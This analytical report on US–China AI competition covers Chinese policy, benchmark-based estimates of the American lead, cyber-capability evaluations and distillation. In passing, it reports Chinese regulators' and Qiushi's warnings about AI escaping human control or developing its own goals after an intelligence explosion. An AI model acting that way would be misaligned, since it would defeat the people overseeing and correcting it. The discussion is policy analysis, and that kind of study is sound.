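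These ambitions became more specific in 2026. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in July Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now called Z.AI abroad), told employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, and promised heavy spending on safety. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). American arguments for a lasting lead rely on this kind of self-improvement, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that only American companies are in the race is weaker now than it was in 2025.

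Critics of the race story point out that Chinese companies have little money to spend. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. But Alibaba is much richer than Zhipu, and in February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that it would not make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer chips and less money, to bet everything on scale. If that is the main reason for their restraint, they might abandon it if they had a better supply of chips.

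Wanting AGI is also different from wanting superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguished the two in a February 2026 interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He described AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses, and superintelligence as something like a living being whose thoughts people might not understand or control. A company that accepts this distinction can pursue AGI as a product without expecting it to conquer anyone. Americans who fear a race usually expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

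### State money, secrecy and the military

The Chinese government gives the industry substantial financial support. RAND lists an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, and in January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing for AI over five years. But that financing is spread across the whole industry, from chips to robots, and is less than a third of the planned investment in Stargate.

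Beijing seems to consider AI researchers a strategic asset. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them for use in negotiations. Yet Chinese companies kept publishing some of their best models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the world's largest open model in August 2026, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. If Beijing regarded the models themselves as decisive weapons, it would have good reason to stop these releases.

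China's military ambitions are clearer. The defence publisher Janes reports that the new Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous and unmanned systems. American worries about Chinese drones, targeting or cyberattacks therefore don't depend on whether Beijing believes in superintelligence, and an army can use all of these long before anyone builds it.

### How Beijing's language changed in 2026

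China's internet regulator included the possibility of AI escaping human control in a safety framework in September 2024, and a year later it added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. So at least one important regulator took something like an intelligence explosion seriously while the State Council was writing an adoption policy that did not mention AGI.

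During 2026 China's leaders spoke about AI in grander and more competitive terms. In January Xi called it an "epoch-making" transformation and urged a whole-of-nation approach. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security, an apparent reference to American chip controls. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint.

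NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that Chen was mostly concerned with threats to the Party's rule, foreign propaganda and spying, and dependence on foreign technology. He also complained that countries with an advantage in AI might monopolise technical standards, but he did not call for China to reach superintelligence first.

In November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with its own goals that threatened human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and it may not reflect a change in policy. By the end of the year, Beijing was treating AI as central to its rivalry with Washington and had publicly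 acknowledged the most extreme risks, but it had not announced a goal of reaching superintelligence before the Americans.

### What public documents can reveal

A government could hide such a goal, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". They add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

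The Five-Year Plan is good evidence of what ordinary ministries and provinces will do, because a decoy plan would send thousands of officials after the wrong goals. It is much weaker evidence about whether China also has a secret programme. Such a programme would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some of the country's best researchers, all of which are hard to hide. Satellites can find a large data centre, as they did at Horinger, but they cannot show whether its computers are being used to serve customers or to train a model for the military.

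Policy can also change faster than a five-year plan suggests. Trivium China notes that AI agents became popular only a few months before the plan came out, and the planners still included them. An account of Beijing's intentions that was accurate in March 2026 might be out of date by 2028.

Much of this debate also wrongly compares the Chinese government's documents with the ambitions of American companies. The American government has not started a Manhattan Project for AGI either, and Trump's AI Action Plan was largely about getting the world to use American technology. Both governments emphasise adoption and exports, while leading companies in both countries say they want to build AGI. The American companies have far more money and chips to build it with.

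### Other ways to describe the competition

Jeffrey Ding's research suggests that China's emphasis on adoption could be the better strategy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he found that the advantage in earlier industrial revolutions went to the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely. Many other accounts credit the country that invented the most important technology or dominated the newest industry.

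In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. The United States had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, which Ding considers more important than having a few brilliant inventors. A century later, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

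On this theory, being first to a more intelligent model matters less than having companies and workers who can use it. The AI+ Initiative is close to the policy that Ding's theory supports, but Ding doubts that China is good at spreading new technology. The theory might fit AI less well than it fits electricity. In all of Ding's cases, people had to learn to use the new technology and improve it. If AI can do some of this work itself, it could spread faster, and being first might matter more.

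China leads on some of the available measures but not others. The International Federation of Robotics counts industrial robots, researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face have counted downloads of open models, and Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 295,000 | About 34,000 |
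| Robots in use per 10,000 factory workers, 2023 | 470 | 295 |
| Share of open-model downloads, year to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |
| Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 | About 16% | About 28% |

China's lead in robots is large, but it is smaller relative to the country's huge factory workforce. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements without advanced AI, so their number is better evidence of where China could use AI than of how much it uses now. The download figures leave out the strongest American models because nobody can download them. Microsoft probably has less data on personal AI use in Chinese apps. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population and more than twice the rate Microsoft reported.

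Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, concludes in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that neither country is likely to win outright. He treats the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, global technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, vehicles and other physical things as separate areas of competition, and a lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker models abroad and put AI into machines and factories. He thinks selling H200 chips to China makes this outcome more likely. He wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared risks.

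Kahl's account avoids the choice between one race and none, but it assumes that no single domain will come to dominate the rest. If AI that improves itself could quickly design better robots, chips and weapons, a lead in models would carry over to the other domains. Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, doubts that even this would be decisive, since Chinese labs would probably follow closely. He prefers to speak of "winning the AI future", which for the United States would include building more power plants and reviving manufacturing.

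In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) reject the idea of a race on different grounds. They argue that one person's use of a model does not stop someone else from using it, so both countries can gain by cooperating. This argument is stronger for medicine or education than for military power, where the security dilemma applies.

China's adoption strategy is also competitive. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the Five-Year Plan as partly an effort to turn new technologies into geopolitical leverage as well as growth. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst and considers China's industry more resilient. The subtitle of his essay *China's AI Strategy*, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao's strategy for winning the civil war, which suggests that Di also hopes to win, though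 his race may be different from Sam Altman's.

### Capability, intention and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Supporters of an American lead can accept much of this and still worry. If Alibaba builds AGI to sell cloud services, the Chinese government can probably get access to it, whatever the government's earlier plans said. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to start late. Amadori and colleagues quote his warning that "if and when the CCP mobilizes", China would become a formidable adversary.

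Something like this happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software by itself. Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.AI said it had done so, according to Mint. The Chinese government did not need a national plan for superintelligence to want this capability once an American company had it.

This is a good reason to protect model weights and restrict China's access to chips, because both limit what Chinese labs can do, whatever they intend. It is a weaker reason for American companies to go faster. If Beijing mostly reacts to American advances, slower American progress might also slow Chinese progress, and the United States would have more time for safety testing than it would against a rival that pushed ahead regardless. Using China as an argument against regulation works only if China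 is already racing, or is close enough behind to overtake the United States during a delay.

Critics answer that treating China as a rival in this race may turn it into one. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge University, whose contributors argue that the idea of an arms race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. Treating China as a rival might also weaken people there who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan, with its opening line about global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety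 guardrails in China.

One participant's remark is weak evidence, and the prophecy did not come true immediately. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published a month after the Action Plan, still left out AGI. Chinese officials became more combative in 2026 at least partly in response to American actions. Mythos would have worried China's security ministry even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. But fear of losing a race is also part of why the United States restricted China's access to chips, and Xi was still complaining about those controls in July. American talk of a race has probably influenced Beijing more through the policies it helped justify than through the talk itself.

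Zhipu's turn to self-improving AI fits both accounts. Critics can say that Zhipu was following American companies and reacting to fear created by American policy, while hawks can reply that any capable lab would have tried the method once it looked promising. The Chinese government's next decisions about computing power may be more informative. Whichever side is to blame, Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of China will no longer hold if the government builds the ultra-large clusters it is studying and reserves them for one lab's attempt at AGI.

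## 2023 to 2026: How large the American lead has been

The argument for keeping an American lead assumes that there is one. Almost every broad comparison of models between 2023 and 2026 put the United States ahead, but estimates of its lead ranged from about six weeks to 14 months. The estimates differed mostly because researchers chose different tests, and partly because they converted score gaps into months differently.

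### From scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because early models fail nearly all the tasks in a hard one and later models pass nearly all of them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

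The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to work out the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. As the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent on the benchmark, and *a* is how steeply scores rise as models improve. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores, so it can compare two models that were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks.

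Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Such figures come from comparing models' scores and release dates. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 25 March, scored 144.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April, scored 146.8. Alibaba had therefore just passed the level Google reached four months earlier, but had not caught up with o3.

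The scores are uncertain, and a small error in a score can shift the estimated lead by months. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. At the top of that range, the model would have beaten xAI's Grok 4, released two weeks earlier, but at the bottom it would have trailed OpenAI's o1, released seven months earlier.

The lag also changes from one release to the next. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on a slightly revised scale, according to Epoch AI (2026). That put it above Grok 4 (July 2025) and below GPT-5 (August 2025), so China's lag was about six months.

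These lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. But people who want to preserve the lead mostly care how long China will take to match today's best American model. That forward-looking lag is a forecast and can be much longer. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that the best Chinese model was about five months behind on the ECI. Yet if both countries' trends continued, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until about March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a likely range of nine to 14.

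### The US government's tests

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, uses a similar method on individual tasks. It assumes that a model's chance *p* of solving a task depends only on the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

If θ equals δ, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e<sup>θ − δ</sup>, so a given difference in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

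CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap therefore multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93 percent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and 99 percent of the time if V4 Pro solves it 90 percent of the time. The difference between the models can therefore look much smaller on an easy test.

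CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
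| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, including all three maths tests. It lost by 14 to 17 percentage points on three others, which involve hacking challenges, rewriting programs in another language, and abstract puzzles.

DeepSeek's technical report left out those three tests. On the benchmarks it included, V4 Pro looked about as good as the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but on CAISI's list it looked more like the eight-month-old GPT-5. There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's list. CAISI committed to it before seeing the results, and it had never published PortBench, so no developer could have trained a model on its answers.

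The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, although two of them, hacking and abstract puzzles, had only one benchmark each. Those two benchmarks therefore made up 40 percent of V4 Pro's result, and CAISI had to estimate the hacking score from part of the test. The size of the gap also depends on what the model is used for, since V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in maths but was far behind it in hacking.

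CAISI has found the same pattern in other Chinese models. In late 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on a maths test, but it scored 40 percent on a set of hacking tasks where GPT-5 scored 74, according to CAISI. In June 2026 Z.AI said its GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would have put it less than two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61.

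### Stanford's 2.7 percent

A month before CAISI tested V4 Pro, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) assessed the gap very differently. Its *AI Index Report 2026* said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent.

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

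That percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the models would win and lose exactly as often as before, but the American lead would fall to 1.6 percent. The difference in points is what matters. Under the usual chess formula, the higher-rated model should win this share of comparisons:

1/(1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) = 0.556

So people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, excluding ties. The figure was 51 percent in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by five points.

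A win rate of 56 percent is a small advantage, but it measures voters' preferences. When two models both answer an everyday question correctly, voters choose by style, and they are unlikely to check a long program line by line. In CAISI's tests, where each task has a right answer, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of success were roughly three times as high. A Chinese model can therefore be nearly as pleasant to use as an American one and still fail more often at difficult work.

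Stanford HAI also acknowledges problems with its evidence. Companies may be able to test several versions of a model on Arena before choosing one, and training on Arena's data improves a model's rating there. A review found that up to 42 percent of the questions in a widely used set of school maths problems were invalid.

### Open-weight models, and tests that developers cannot see

British officials wanted to know how long companies have to fix their systems before a hacking ability found only in closed models appears in a model that anyone can download. That delay also gives some indication of how far China is behind, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

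*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

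The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind. But in *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) thinks the difference fits a wider pattern in which open-weight models look strong but do less well on unfamiliar problems. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run a private benchmark called WeirdML, measured how long open models took to match closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the researchers chose a series of scores, such as 50 percent and 55 percent, and counted the months between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

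In this analysis, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers train on public tests or very similar questions, intentionally or not. The researchers suspect that the gap is even wider in real work, because American labs have more business customers and pay less attention to benchmarks.

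Other factors could explain part of the difference. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. The researchers also used Anthropic's Claude for the initial choice of which comparisons to include, although they overruled it in some cases.

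Studies disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed on cyber tasks, while *How far behind are open models?* found that it had grown since R1. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Edwards and Emberson published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out in June.

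### Kimi K3 as a test case

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. The best American models on general sale were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one week old. K3's results depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, web page design | 1,679 (first) | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
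| Arena, text | Ninth | – |
| Artificial Analysis index, July | Third | First and second |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard maths | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| Taking full control through a browser flaw | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

The web design and maths figures come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, and the text ranking from The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an index.

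The last two results come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first of these tests, a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and has to build an attack that exploits it. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so on about half the tasks.

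The zero understates K3's ability. Models also get partial credit for completing earlier stages of an attack, and K3 earned 32 percent of that credit. In CAISI's tests a few weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 had earned 38 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. K3 also completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated company had no active defenders. The two institutes called their results preliminary. They had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores are higher than an ordinary customer could get.

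#### How far behind K3 was

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent, and none covered hacking, biology or long documents. The Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary version of the ECI, which adjusts for how hard each benchmark is, K3 scored 155.5 and was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

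The two scales also produce opposite forecasts. If current trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never catch up on the ECI. Neither forecast is very reliable, because both extrapolate far ahead from a short run of data.

Other informed guesses were closer to the ECI figure. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, most likely six. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 at agent-based coding, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on benchmarks.

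The low price that impressed many commentators also mattered less in use, because K3 needs a lot of tokens to finish a task. Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

#### Three uses of one model

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the "commanding lead" was gone. It relied mainly on Arena, where K3 ranked first for web design and ahead of Opus 4.8 for text. K3 led Fable 5 in web design by 48 points, so people would prefer its pages about 57 percent of the time. Stanford HAI had treated an American lead of nearly the same size in text as no gap. The article did mention that American labs were already building stronger models and that Moonshot might have distilled American models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the headline.

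David Sacks had by then left the post of AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He wrote on X that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race", he added, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

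Regulation could shrink the American lead by delaying American models, but K3's results are not evidence that it did. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both on sale and ahead of K3 on the broad indexes. An American approval process also could not have improved a Chinese model's ability to design web pages.

Six days after Sacks's post, UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited them as proof of American dominance in AI. He had used CAISI's work similarly in October 2025, when he wrote after its tests of several DeepSeek models that "DeepSeek lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering", according to Tom's Hardware (2025). The 2026 results supported the claim of a large American lead in hacking, but they did not measure web design, medicine or ordinary office work. UK AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other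 abilities from its tests.

Within a week, a Trump adviser had used K3 to argue that America might lose the race and a cabinet secretary had used it to argue that America was winning, and both could cite real test results.

#### After the launch

By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

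The timing of releases explains much of this movement. thezvi writes that China appears to fall one day further behind for every day it does not release a model, and then appears to catch up all at once when it does. Estimates made in the week of a Chinese launch therefore show the lag near its lowest point. An American launch the following week can add months to the estimated lag, even though Chinese capabilities have not declined.

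Moonshot closed some of the gap again with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Čínské překvapení*, an article in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that the model beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a number of coding and agent tests after two months in which the American lead had grown. Moonshot deliberately limited the model's hacking abilities during training, so a cyber test like the one Lutnick cited would be a weaker measure of how far behind the company is. A low score could reflect Moonshot's caution as well as a lack of skill.

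### Why the estimates differ

The backward-looking estimates for 2025 and 2026 fall into a rough order when they are sorted by length:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 with American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | V4 Pro with American models | About 2 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open with closed models, 2026 | 4 |
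| scaling01, preliminary ECI | Kimi K3 with American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Open with closed models | 4–6 |
| UK AISI | Open with closed models, cyber only | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with American models | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Open with closed models | 8–10 |

The estimated lags are shortest on tests that developers chose themselves or that concentrate on coding and agents, and longest on tests that developers could not see in advance. None of these estimates supports President Trump's claim of a lead of a year or more, although Epoch AI recorded a lag of 14 months at one point after 2023.

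#### Testing budgets

Testers limit how much text a model may produce because long tests are expensive. CAISI allowed the equivalent of a million tokens on its hacking and PortBench tasks, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. It thinks such limits help explain why its SWE-Bench scores are lower than other testers'. A cap puts models that need a lot of text to reach the right answer at a disadvantage.

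A limit on tokens also does not account for price. At advertised rates, one attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times. If the model gets stuck at the same step every time, the extra attempts are useless, but if it succeeds one time in 50, at least one of the 70 attempts would probably succeed. UK AISI believes its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

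Small choices in the test set-up can also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths with a prompt that Z.AI had recommended, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

#### The testers' interests

Nearly everyone who measures the gap has a stake in the answer. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with it. CAISI is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad and decides which chips China may buy.

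Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, questioned CAISI's independence in an August 2026 letter to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) wrote that the White House had ousted one head of CAISI after four days, and that another had resigned after three months. He also cited reports that officials had stopped CAISI from publishing some assessments. Publishing only some test results can mislead readers even if each published result is accurate.

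There is no sign that CAISI altered any scores. It published its method and the results for each benchmark, including the ones where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, and it ran the K3 tests with the British. It also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of a four-month-old American model, a result that an agency trying to flatter its own country would have no reason to make up.

It is hard to say whether a given company would prefer a narrow or a wide estimate of the American lead. A narrow estimate helps a lab seeking subsidies, freedom from regulation or tighter chip controls, while a wide one helps a lab selling shares or asking for time to work on safety.

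#### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use, but American labs have stronger ones that they have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, well above K3's 155.5 in July. He suspects that American labs were holding back their best models that summer because they were unsure what the government would allow. If he is right, China seemed to gain ground partly because American companies withheld better models.

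Whether unreleased models should count depends on why the lead matters. They don't affect competition for customers, since a hospital in Brazil can choose only among models that are on sale. But a lab can use an unreleased model to improve its next one, and a government might use one to find flaws in a rival's networks. For those purposes, the American lead is probably larger than it appears from released models. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, though they have usually had more reason than American labs to release theirs quickly.

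### When a month contains more progress

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 8 points. If the rate doubled to 28 points a year, the same lag would equal a gap of about 16 points.

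| Speed of progress | Gap at a 4-month lag | Gap at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 28 points a year | 9.3 points | 16.3 points |

China could cut its lag from seven months to four and still end up further behind in capability if the pace of progress doubled in the meantime. Something like this may already have happened. Edwards and Emberson found that open models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, which implies that the frontier had been advancing by about 24 points a year. The gap was as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

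Evidence that AI progress was speeding up grew stronger in November 2026. The evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also analyzed data from OpenAI and found that the error OpenAI's base models make when predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

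Neither result converts directly into ECI points. The OpenAI figure measures prediction, and nobody knows exactly how much better a model becomes at useful work when its predictions improve. The Anthropic estimate covers one company and tasks with clear instructions, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But both point the same way, and they concern the two companies that set the American frontier.

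For some purposes, the number of months still matters more than the size of the capability gap. A bank that needs five months to fix its software is vulnerable if open-weight models gain a dangerous hacking ability in four, however far the best closed models have advanced by then. The size of the gap matters more in a direct contest between two countries at a single moment.

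## 2026: Distillation and how easily followers catch up

Chinese models may have stayed within months of American ones partly because Chinese developers train them on American models' answers. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. If the accusations are true, the United States could be paying for progress that China gets cheaply.

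### How distillation works

A developer who wants to distil a stronger model, called the teacher, goes through roughly these steps:

1. Collect or write prompts, such as programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, if possible with its step-by-step reasoning.
3. Throw out the bad answers, often by having a model grade them.
4. Train the weaker model, called the student, to predict the saved text one token at a time, which makes it more likely to answer as the teacher did.
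5. Improve the student further with reinforcement learning.

The reasoning is valuable because a worked solution may give the student model hundreds of useful steps to imitate, far more than the answer alone. American companies therefore hide or summarise most of their models' reasoning.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps most in the fourth step, especially when the student model is new to a field. A typical dataset for this step has about a million prompts, and a lot of work remains afterwards. Lambert thinks distillation helps much less with reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of a model's final ability. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher.

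Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a more alarming account of distillation. In the company's own experiments, distillation produced large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than Chinese labs had collected. It also helped student models gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied text contained little about those subjects, but it did not transfer the teacher model's safeguards.

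Distillation is cheap because someone else has already paid to create the teacher model. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Chinese labs probably prefer it to hiring human experts because it costs far less for similar quality, and that the American lab Zyphra distils for the same reason. Chinese companies need such savings. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

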